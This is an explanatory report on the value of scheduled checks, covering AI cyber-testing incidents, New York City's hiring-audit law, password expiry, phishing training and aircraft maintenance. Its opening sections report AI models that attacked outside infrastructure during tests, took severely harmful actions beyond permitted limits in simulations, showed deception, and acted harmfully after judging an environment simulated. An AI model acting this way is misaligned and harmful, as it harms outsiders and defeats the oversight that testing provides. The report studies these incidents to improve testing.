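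Investigating these incidents then takes more expert time. After its work at OpenAI, METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, and AISI wants METR to review its case too. This leaves METR's staff less time to look for failures in new models.

The clearest example of delay is OpenAI's pause of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and Axios reported that OpenAI was also delaying the release of its Astra model. OpenAI refers to "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. The failed test does not explain all of the delay, because OpenAI was also tightening its safeguards in response to Astra's abilities.

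Of testing's drawbacks, its effect on other safety work is the hardest to measure. In April, before it knew of any of these incidents, Anthropic began a large effort to strengthen its security and reassigned about 150 product engineers to it. Anthropic overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside partners. Its staff were also struggling with warnings from another automated check for faulty training environments. They sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms and left the environments in use. More frequent testing would add to this kind of backlog unless a company also assigned people to deal with the findings.

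### Whether the discoveries justified the risk

AISI argues that its job is to uncover this kind of behaviour so that people can understand and address it before more capable models spread. Its evaluation revealed a kind of deception that had until recently been largely theoretical. OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to begin its own search, and Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviours it found.

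The claim that the tests gave warning before release is weaker. Anthropic discovered the Opus 4.6 incident in August, six months after its February Risk Report described that model as the company's most capable. Anthropic's tests had brought out the dangerous behaviour in time, but nobody had looked at the results. Selected partners were already using Mythos 5, without its cyber safeguards, when AISI caught it.

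The behaviour was also partly a product of the test conditions. OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Ordinary customers were therefore at less risk than the incidents suggest. The incidents are more relevant to partners who use the models without filters and to developers who run them internally.

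Testers did not need to endanger outsiders to learn most of this. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, the simulation's designers knew what to look for because of the real incidents. The two newer models also took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so their rates may not carry over to real systems.

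The record supports continuing to test for dangerous cyber abilities, in sealed environments with monitoring that can end a run. It gives little support to the view that the incidents were necessary to gain the knowledge. Hugging Face and the other organisations had not agreed to be affected, and the precautions that Anthropic now requires take little work compared with the investigations. A developer without such precautions would increase the danger by running the tests more often, and might not learn of an attack until months later.

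## Annual audits required by law: New York City's hiring algorithms

The developers described so far set their own schedules and could change them, but New York City has imposed one by law. Since July 2023, the city has let employers use certain hiring algorithms only if an independent auditor has tested them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results.

The annual audits required by Local Law 144 are among the few scheduled AI procedures that outsiders have studied in operation. They have shown that few employers publish an audit and that the city has done little to check the published audits. No one yet knows whether hiring became fairer, partly because of how the city designed the law.

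### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Under the city's later rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight can therefore fall outside the law, even if the score decides many applications.

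An employer whose tool is within the law has four main duties:

- It must have an audit no more than a year old. After a year it has to stop using the tool until an auditor tests it again.
- It must use an auditor who had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and who neither works for nor has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.
- It must post the audit's date, the source of the data and the results for each group on its website, and keep them there for at least six months after it last uses the tool.
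- It must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days beforehand. They can ask for another selection process, but the law doesn't oblige the employer to provide one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

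Local Law 144 does not require a tool to pass its audit. In one invented example from the city's rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a high score only a third as often as the best-scoring groups. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool unchanged without breaking the law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The law relies on applicants to avoid employers with bad results, and on employers and vendors to want better ones.

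### How an auditor calculates the impact ratio

Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software passes 80 of the men and 60 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 40 percent and 30 percent. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate:

impact ratio for women = 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination that needs investigating. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

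In a small group, one person can move the ratio across the 0.8 line. In another example from the City of New York, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. Even with 100 applicants in each of two groups, an unbiased tool that selects 40 percent of applicants on average will, by chance, have a ratio below 0.8 in about one audit in five. With 1,000 in each group, this almost never happens.

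The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because ratios for such small groups can be unreliable. The smallest groups therefore get the least protection from the audit. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted 20 percent of ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. A typing test for typists and a tool that marks people down for gaps in employment might both score 0.75, even though only the typing test measures a skill the job needs.

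The audit also does not show how the tool behaves after a change. Auditors normally use data from past applications, so a recent change affects only part of the data. Suppose a tool selects 40 percent of men all year, and 40 percent of women until an update at the start of October cuts their rate to 28 percent. If applications arrive steadily, an audit of that calendar year reports a ratio of 0.925, although the updated tool's ratio is 0.70. The next yearly audit would show the lower figure, fifteen months after the update. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the law lets employers exclude particular periods from the data if they disclose it. The rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect.

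The ratio doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. In the example of 400 applicants, 20 fewer women than men reached an interview, but the women who were rejected may or may not have been qualified, and a human recruiter might have treated them better or worse. No law requires employers to publish the same figures for human reviewers, so an applicant who asks to avoid the software can't tell whether a human reviewer would be less biased.

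### How many employers published an audit

About four months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits as a job applicant would. The students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students found. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shop or warehouse jobs.

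| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students often clicked through more than a dozen pages without finding what they were looking for, and many of the documents they took for audits were something else.

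Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these figures. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, but it may also not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law. The lack of an audit therefore shows neither compliance nor a violation, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Two employers using identical software can have different duties, depending on how much weight each claims to give the score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

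The city keeps no central register of tools or audits. If employers had to declare every hiring algorithm they use, including those they believe the law doesn't cover, the city could at least count how many tools should have an audit.

### What the published audits found

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, nine of which were below 0.8. One ratio below 0.8 is enough for a tool to fall short of the four-fifths rule. The ratios came from only 13 different reports, because some employers posted the same one, and anywhere from one to nine of those reports could contain a low ratio.

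Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. A low ratio can become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost much more than the city's fines. In interviews for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study of 16 experts and practitioners, people in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also identified an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic groups. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

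*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed the documents that employers produced under the law. But even a complete collection of published audits leaves out those that employers kept private.

The same figures could also mean that the audits worked. An employer that receives a bad result in private might drop the tool, or have the vendor correct it and publish only the later, better result. Bad results would then be rare because employers had acted on them. Readers can't tell from the published reports whether employers are acting on bad results or hiding them. The city could find out by requiring auditors to send it every result, including those employers don't post.

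### How the city checked compliance

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for enforcement, relies mainly on public complaints.

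The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring algorithms, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

The Comptroller's staff also re-examined 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, but the staff found at least 17 potential problems involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting.

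These tests measured how often the city's own checks worked. If all 17 problems were real, the department's reviews had about a 6% chance of detecting a problem. If a valid complaint had a one-in-four chance of reaching the department and then received an equally reliable review, it would have led to a finding about once in 70 times. The Comptroller called the violations only potential, so the department may have done somewhat better.

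All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison excludes employers that published none. Serious violations may be more common among those employers. The department also did not routinely identify the dates of audits or monitor whether employers renewed them. In the law's first two years, the city therefore made little attempt to enforce the one-year limit on audits, which is central to the law.

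Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department could do so but rarely did. The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence means little, since an agency that receives only a quarter of test complaints will probably see few real ones. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one in part, and it promised to monitor the annual requirement. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the 17 potential problems.

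Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division for complex investigations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The alert includes algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated employment tools, but most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, fees and subscriptions. Law firms and audit companies, including Timko and Schmidt's firm, which sells audits under this law, earn money from employers who expect tougher enforcement, so their forecasts deserve some caution.

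### Whether hiring changed

No published study appears to have measured whether the audits changed who gets hired. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

The researchers did find one change in behaviour. An employer told them that it uses such software elsewhere but, to comply with the law, doesn't use it for jobs in New York City. This helped applicants only if the employer's alternative was less biased, and the employer didn't have to publish any figures showing whether it was.

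Supporters mostly describe what the law makes possible. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) credits laws of this kind with giving workers new ways to challenge automated decisions. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) presents Local Law 144 as the first of its kind in the nation. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but credit it with creating a market for auditors and making more information public. Applicants may come to benefit from these effects, but an employer can publish an audit every year without changing how it hires.

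A better study would compare selection rates for each group before and after July 2023, in New York and in other places where employers use the same software. If the gaps between groups narrowed more in New York, the law would be a plausible cause. This study would need data that vendors hold, which the city could make them share. Researchers could also send matched fictitious applications to employers with and without published audits, although employers that publish may already have been fairer.

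### Yearly duties for frontier developers

Lawmakers have since set intervals for safety checks at companies that develop the most capable AI models. Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act provide for yearly reviews of developers' safety frameworks, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets intervals for updating safety documents. A review by a company's own staff is a weaker check than an outside audit, because the reviewers may share the assumptions that caused a fault.

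Null compliance should be less of a problem here than in New York. Only a few well-known companies build such models, so a missing document would be easy to notice. A regulator would still need staff who can recognise a poor audit, and the city's department apparently lacked such staff or did not use them.

A year is also a long time for this technology, as the change of models between Facchini's audits showed. By the exposure-time formula, a lasting fault would remain for an average of 223 days under yearly audits that each had a 0.9 probability of finding it. Auditors who check only procedures, as in Anthropic's compliance review, could also miss a broken safeguard.

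### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a different arrangement, in which staff from four outside AI safety and research organisations work as "embedded assessors". They can follow the company's work as it happens instead of arriving once a year. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the assessors will have access to some internal models, training processes and employees. They can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

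In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics argue that the programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, said that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

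OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally. The company had also fired three safety employees, who later said they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

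That attack shows why access to staff and messages matters. An assessor who could read internal discussions might have noticed the warnings OpenAI had weeks before the break-in and asked why the tests were continuing. One limited to approved employees and a fixed assignment would have learned of the warnings only if somebody mentioned them, and a yearly auditor would probably have arrived after the attack.

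Embedded assessors depend on the company, which sets their access and can redact what they publish. A law requiring audits can give outsiders rights that don't depend on the company's goodwill, though New York's law gives auditors few such rights. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by requiring an annual public list of what the assessors asked to see, what the company refused and what it removed from their reports.

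## Regular password changes and annual phishing training

Nobody has yet measured whether New York's yearly audits make hiring fairer, but researchers have tested two older routines from computer security. Many employers make staff change their passwords every few months and take a yearly course on recognising phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Organisations adopted both widely before anyone had tested them in large real-world studies. The US agency that writes federal password guidelines has since advised against regular changes, while annual training remains common despite weak results.

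### Why passwords expired

The main argument for regular password changes is that a stolen password stops working at the next change, even if nobody has noticed the theft. Guessing was also slower when the rule was new, so if an attacker needed months of computing to find a password, a monthly change could replace it before they found it. The US Department of Defense issued a guideline on managing passwords in 1985, and by 2010 nearly everyone in the field accepted regular changes as basic good practice.

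A forced password change is a repair made without first checking whether the account needs it, whereas the AI tests described earlier are checks. Everyone replaces their password, including the great majority whose passwords are still secret. If thefts happen at random times and the old password gives no clue to the new one, a 90-day rule leaves a thief with access for 45 days on average. Even the rule's defenders conceded that it does nothing about a thief who does all the damage on the first day.

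### Guessing the new password from the old one

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether changing a password shuts out someone who knows the old one. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where staff and students had to choose a new password every three months. For each account, they had 4 to 15 passwords in the order the owner had used them. The accounts gave access to email and payroll, so their owners had good reason to choose carefully.

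The researchers unscrambled 31,075 of the passwords, then listed 534 small edits a person might make to an old password, such as raising a digit by one, capitalising a letter or moving a symbol to the other end. They used four-fifths of the accounts to train a program to choose which edits to try first. To test it, they gave it one old password from each of the remaining accounts and counted how often it found a later one.

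When the program could make unlimited guesses and combine up to three edits, it found the later password in 41 percent of accounts, in under three seconds on average. An attacker can guess without limit after copying an encrypted file or a list of scrambled passwords. A login page usually locks the account after a few wrong attempts, and with only five guesses the program succeeded in about 13 percent of accounts.

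In *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea*, Schneier gives the example of someone who meets the requirement by changing "tarheels#1" to "tArheels#1", then to "taRheels#1". This satisfies a rule against reusing a password, and the owner can still remember it, but a thief can follow the pattern too. People who had made such edits before tended to make them again, and for their accounts the program's success rate with unlimited guesses rose to 63 percent.

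Choosing stronger passwords did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues divided the accounts into fifths by the estimated strength of their passwords. The program broke 54 percent of the weakest fifth and 22 percent of the next, but 40 to 44 percent of each of the three strongest. The researchers suggest that someone who worked hard to invent a good password is reluctant to start again three months later, though they did not test this explanation.

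The 41 percent figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the researchers could use only the 7,752 accounts for which they had already recovered a suitable password. If the attack would have failed on every excluded account, the rate falls to about 31 percent. But their list of edits was far from complete, and they would have found more passwords with a longer one.

These rates can be put into the exposure-time formula, where d is now the probability that a change locks the thief out. Under a 90-day rule, average access rises from 45 days to about 108 days for a thief who can guess without limit (d = 0.59), but only to 58 days for a thief limited to five guesses after each change (d = 0.87). These averages are too low if the same people keep making predictable changes, as the study indicates they do. The changes still stopped most of the simulated thieves, but the research shows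 that the benefit of expiry was much smaller than the rule's supporters assumed, and the rule also had drawbacks.

### The benefit in the best case

In *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies*, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) calculated the most that expiry could help against an attacker who works through all possible passwords. They found the benefit small, even if people choose a completely new password each time.

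A simple version of the calculation shows why. Suppose that every password is random and that an attacker needs exactly one year to try them all. Without changes, the attacker is certain to succeed within the year. If the owner's password changes so that the year has n equal periods, the attacker can try only 1/n of the possibilities in each period, and then has to start again. The chance of success during the year is

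1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

The attacker's chance of success is 68 percent with quarterly changes and 65 percent with monthly changes. It never falls below about 63 percent, however often the password changes, because a change can move the password into the part of the list the attacker is about to try as easily as out of it. If the attacker can try only a tenth of the possibilities in a year, quarterly changes reduce the chance of success from 10 percent to 9.6 percent.

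Adding one random character to the password helps far more, and the owner has to learn the longer password only once. A keyboard has 95 characters, so the attacker who needed a year would now need 95 years, and would have about a 1 percent chance of succeeding in the first year.

This calculation applies to guessing. Changing a stolen password can still lock out the thief if the new password is unrelated to the old one and the thief has not already found another way in. But neither study compared how often attackers took over real accounts with and without expiry, so the studies don't show how many break-ins the rule prevented.

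### How NIST retired the rule

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, writes digital identity guidelines for the federal government, and many private organisations follow them voluntarily. According to ISACA's *NIST’s New Password Rule Book*, earlier NIST guidelines supported regular password resets and strict rules on which characters a password must contain.

NIST reversed this advice in June 2017, in a new version of Special Publication 800-63B. It said organisations "SHOULD NOT" require arbitrary changes, such as periodic ones, but had to force a change if there was evidence that someone had compromised the password. NIST explained that people tend to choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and that they often make the new one by changing the old one in a common way. If an attacker has the old password, the change gives a false sense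 of security.

In July 2025, the current version of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 2017 text, which NIST had last updated in 2020. The new version turns the recommendation into a prohibition. Organisations that follow it "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", and evidence of compromise remains the trigger for a forced change.

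NIST took seven years after the North Carolina study to advise against requiring regular password changes, and another eight to forbid it. In its 2017 guidelines, NIST also encouraged longer passwords and told organisations to reject passwords known to be insecure. These measures address guessing more directly than scheduled changes do.

Many organisations were slower to drop regular password changes. *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*, by Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues, described them as common at universities and government organisations in 2018, a year after NIST had advised against them. Microsoft removed expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, appeared in 2022 and still required a change every 90 days where a password was the only protection, unless the organisation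 continuously assessed the security of its accounts.

Part of the reason is that people had not heard about the advice against password expiry. When NIST published a draft of the stricter wording in 2024, much of the discussion treated the advice as new. Sakimura pointed out in *NIST SP800-63B-4 2pd password standards have been followed since 2017* that it was seven years old. Hickford (2024) told NIST in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration* that many security professionals he had worked with still believed NIST recommended expiry. He asked it to add the sentence "Passwords SHALL NOT expire", which does not appear in the final rule. This is one person's experience, but it fits the reaction Sakimura describes.

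The rule is also easy to defend inside an organisation. An auditor can confirm a 90-day setting in a minute, but judging whether staff would notice a stolen password takes much longer. A manager who switches expiry off may get the blame for the next break-in, even if a regular change would not have prevented it. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) traces such rules to past security concerns. An organisation that never recorded which concern a rule was for will find it hard to tell when that concern has passed.

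### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Phishing training has had a more direct test. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Between January and October 2023, the organisation sent each employee a simulated phishing email in each of eight months. Anyone who clicked the link failed that month's test.

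The organisation randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. People in four groups saw a training page as soon as they clicked. Some pages gave general advice, and others explained the email the person had just clicked on. Each kind had a plain version and an interactive version with questions. The fifth group, the control, saw only an error message. The organisation also varied the order of the emails so that the researchers could separate the effect of training from the difficulty of a particular email.

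Training reduced the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points on average. The effect was too consistent to be chance, but the failure rate depended far more on which email was sent, as a selection of the ten emails shows.

| Subject of the email | Failed, control group | Failed, the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment in benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
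| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Changing the subject of a phishing email from a password reset to vacation policy raises the click rate by much more than training lowers it. By the eighth month, 56 percent of employees had clicked on at least one phishing email, including hundreds who had avoided all seven earlier ones.

Few people used the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of them. In the interactive groups, people who completed a session had 19 percent lower odds of failing later phishing tests than those who did not, but people who finish optional training may be more careful to begin with. Completing more sessions brought no further improvement. The training reached only those who clicked, typically about a tenth of recipients, although most of the others were likely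 to click eventually.

UC San Diego Health separately requires every employee to take a security course once a year, much of it about this kind of deception. The due date depends on when each employee joined, so in any month some had just finished the course, others had taken it nearly a year before, and about 16 percent were overdue. The researchers could therefore check whether employees did worse as more time passed since the course.

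People did not become more likely to fail as time passed after the course. For each additional 30 days, the odds of failing were multiplied by 0.998, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.996 to 1.000. Over a year, that would lower the odds by about 2 percent, a negligible difference that may be due to chance. The interval is narrow enough to rule out any substantial loss of protection during the year.

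This is the result most relevant to choosing an interval, but it does not prove the course is useless. Everyone had to take it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. A course that taught people something they never forgot would produce the same flat line. Ho and colleagues consider such lasting learning unlikely, because in earlier experiments gains on security quizzes disappeared after four or five months, and in one case after a month. Either way, the organisation had no evidence that repeating the course every year achieved anything, since staff would not need a lasting lesson again so soon and would not benefit from repeating one that never worked.

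A small effect can still prevent some harm. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the health system blocks half of the roughly 30 million emails it receives each month, and that some 15,000 dangerous ones could get through even if its defences were 99.9 percent effective. If people clicked on those as often as on the simulated emails, a reduction of 1.7 points would prevent about 255 clicks a month and leave more than 1,800. Ho and colleagues suggest that money might achieve more if spent on technical defences, such as physical security keys or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. The health system's security chief, Scott Currie, still relies on both technology and training.

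### Why other studies found larger effects

Many earlier studies were much more favourable to training. In laboratory experiments, trained people were better at spotting phishing and remembered what they had learned for at least several days. Hillman and colleagues (2023) found that employees at a real organisation failed phishing exercises less often as the exercises went on. Siadati and colleagues (2017) analysed eight months of exercises with 19,000 employees and concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive attacks. In a sample of 7,089 Korean organisations, Kweon and colleagues (2021) found fewer security incidents at those that spent more time on training.

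Laboratory volunteers have set aside time to learn, and in one experiment they spent 15 minutes on the training material. At UC San Diego Health, most people closed the training page before they could have read it. The laboratory results may therefore be correct about what training can teach an attentive person but be a poor guide to how much it helps a busy nurse.

In studies that follow one group over time, the effect of changing the emails can be mistaken for learning. If the first email is about vacation policy and the last is about a password reset, the failure rate could fall from 31 to 2 percent without anyone having learned anything. Hillman and colleagues had no untrained group to reveal this. Siadati and colleagues used a better method, choosing emails at random and adjusting statistically for differences, but they did not assign training at random. The Korean comparison is between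 whole organisations, and those that invest in training may also have better filters and more security staff.

Randomised trials in working organisations have been consistently less encouraging. Caputo and colleagues (2014) found no significant difference between trained and untrained employees over three rounds. Lain and colleagues (2022) followed 14,000 employees for 15 months, and those who received training failed more often than those who did not. A smaller 2024 study by Lain and colleagues found a modest improvement, but emails that only warned people about the consequences of failing worked just as well, so the reminder may have been the useful part.

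The San Diego trial has limits too. It covered one organisation and counted clicks, not stolen passwords or infected computers. It also did not measure whether training led people to report suspicious emails sooner, which can protect colleagues who have not yet opened them. Faster reporting could justify a training programme even if the training barely reduced clicking, but the programme's supporters would have to measure that.

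Organisations have reasons to continue phishing training regardless of its results. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends annual training and monthly simulated attacks for medium and large healthcare organisations, and regulations and insurers' guidelines also encourage training. Like a password setting, a completed course is easy to verify. About 84 percent of staff at UC San Diego Health were up to date with their training, but this does not measure whether they could recognise a phishing email.

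### What carries over to tests of AI models

People who had to change their passwords kept to the rule by making the smallest change it allowed. A developer under pressure to pass a retest might do the same, for instance by training the model to refuse the exact attacks that had succeeded. Testers could use the North Carolina method to check whether a developer has repaired a fault or only blocked one example of it. They would take the attacks that the developer says it has fixed, apply a standard list of small edits, and count how many work again. If many do, the developer has not repaired the underlying faults, even if the model now resists every original attack.

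The phishing results are another reason for red teams to try new attacks on a model's previous version as well. The choice of email changed the failure rate far more than training did. Similarly, if a red team uses different attacks on each version, it could mistake the effect of the attacks for a change in the model.

NIST replaced scheduled password changes with changes prompted by evidence of compromise, a rule that is harder to apply to AI development. An organisation can detect a stolen password through unusual logins or lists of leaked passwords, without forcing anyone to change theirs. An AI developer often gets its evidence from the red-team test itself. Anthropic's missing filters also disabled the logs that might have revealed misuse, so a check that depended on signs of trouble might never have been triggered. A developer that stopped scheduled tests would miss whatever they would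 have found, while an organisation loses little by ending routine password changes that rarely work.

The burden also falls on different people. If 10,000 employees each spend five minutes on a password change four times a year, they lose more than 3,300 working hours, and each has a new password to remember every time. A model test mainly takes up the developer's own staff and computing, so a modest benefit can justify it more easily. However, the cybersecurity tests of July 2026 harmed outsiders, and users bear some of the burden when a developer responds to a failed test by making its model refuse more requests.

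The trial's design is perhaps the most useful thing to copy. UC San Diego Health already ran simulated attacks, and it learned whether the training worked by varying that routine. A company that operates several hundred similar AI agents could randomly assign half of them to red-team tests every month and the rest to tests every six months, then give them all the same thorough test at the end of the year. It would have to apply urgent repairs to both groups, which would blur the comparison, but it could still record which group's tests found each fault and how long the fault had lasted.

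## Aircraft maintenance: when overhaul at fixed intervals was dropped

Airline mechanics used to remove each aircraft part after a set number of flying hours, take it apart and rebuild it, whether or not anything was wrong with it. Airlines gave up most of these overhauls once their own records showed that the work reduced failures in few parts. They kept many scheduled checks, though, especially for equipment that can break without anyone noticing.

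### The belief in a right overhaul age

US authorities began to require inspections and overhauls at fixed intervals around the 1930s, according to Zwingelstein's *Nowlan and Heap's reliability-based maintenance method* (2015). It seemed obvious that mechanical parts become more likely to fail as they wear out, and that an overhaul makes them as good as new. If so, every part had a right age for overhaul, and engineers only had to find it.

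*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978) describes how overhaul at fixed intervals lost support. Nowlan and Heap worked at United Airlines and wrote the book for the US Department of Defense. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8, in 1959, set overhaul ages for 339 items. Planners were supposed to choose ages well within each item's service life, but they didn't know the service lives. For the 55 items that mechanics later removed most often, the chosen ages had little relation to actual failure rates.

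To decide whether to lengthen an overhaul interval, airlines took apart a few units that had reached the limit and judged whether they could have run longer. In 1959 one inspection team examined two types of piston engine. The team recommended a longer interval for the first type because, although few engines had survived to their limit of 1,300 hours, those few looked good. It advised against an extension for the second type, since the engines looked worn, even though many had reached their limit. Analysts who studied the failure records expected no sudden change in either engine at higher ages, and the airline extended both intervals. Inspectors could see wear but couldn't tell how much longer a worn part would last, and the second type eventually ran for 3,300 hours between overhauls despite an unfavourable inspection report at every step.

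In 1960 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tried adjusting overhaul intervals according to how often engines shut down in flight. If an airline's turbine engines had more than 0.20 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours over the past three months, the airline had to cut the interval by 100 hours. If the rate was below 0.10, the airline could add 200 hours. Airlines objected, partly because chance had too much influence on the rate, and the scheme was short-lived.

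Shutdown rates measured over three months can vary widely by chance. For example, an airline whose engines run for 20,000 hours a quarter, with a true rate of 0.15 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, would expect three shutdowns. By chance alone, it would have five or more in about 18 percent of quarters and would have to shorten its overhaul interval. In about 20 percent of quarters, it would have one or none and would get the longest extension. An AI developer that changed its test interval each quarter based on a handful of findings would also be reacting mostly to chance.

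### What the failure records showed

United's analysts calculated, for each type of item, the chance that a unit reaching a given age would fail soon afterwards. If that chance climbs steeply at some age, an overhaul just before then could prevent failures. An age limit achieves nothing if the chance stays level, because an old unit is then no more likely to fail soon than a newer one. Nowlan and Heap sorted the results into six patterns, and the table here combines the last three in one row.

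| Chance of failure as the item ages | Share of items |
|---|---|
| High at first, then low and steady, then a steep rise | 4% |
| Steady or slowly rising, then a steep rise | 2% |
| Slowly rising, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| Level after an early rise, level throughout, or high at first and then level or rising very slowly | 89% |

Only 6 percent of the items had a clear wear-out age. Another 5 percent became gradually more likely to fail as they aged, and a few of those might also have benefited from an age limit. These percentages count types of item, not failures or accidents, so they don't measure how much of the danger age limits could reduce. Tyres, brake pads and the aircraft's structure do wear out. Airlines also kept discarding some turbine disks at a fixed age, because a broken disk can destroy far more than the engine.

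A tyre usually fails through worn tread, at a fairly predictable age. A complex item such as an engine can fail in many ways. Its hundreds of parts have different average lives, so its failures spread out over time rather than clustering around one age.

Even when older units fail more often, an overhaul may not be worth its cost. One type of jet engine on the Boeing 737 had 552 failures per million operating hours without an age limit. United calculated that overhauling every engine at 2,000 hours would reduce the failures to 416, but mechanics would also have to overhaul 302 engines that had not failed. The workshop would handle 166 more engines to prevent 136 failures. Counting only workshop costs, the age limit would save money only if an overhaul cost less than 45 percent as much as repairing a failed engine.

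In 1963 United began to let selected components on the DC-8 and Boeing 720 stay in service without a fixed overhaul limit, while it took apart a small sample of the oldest. Reliability did not fall, but engineers were also improving the equipment, and Nowlan and Heap say the improvements more than offset any slight rise in failures with age. The results therefore show that United could drop the limits without losing reliability, but they do not show that age had no effect.

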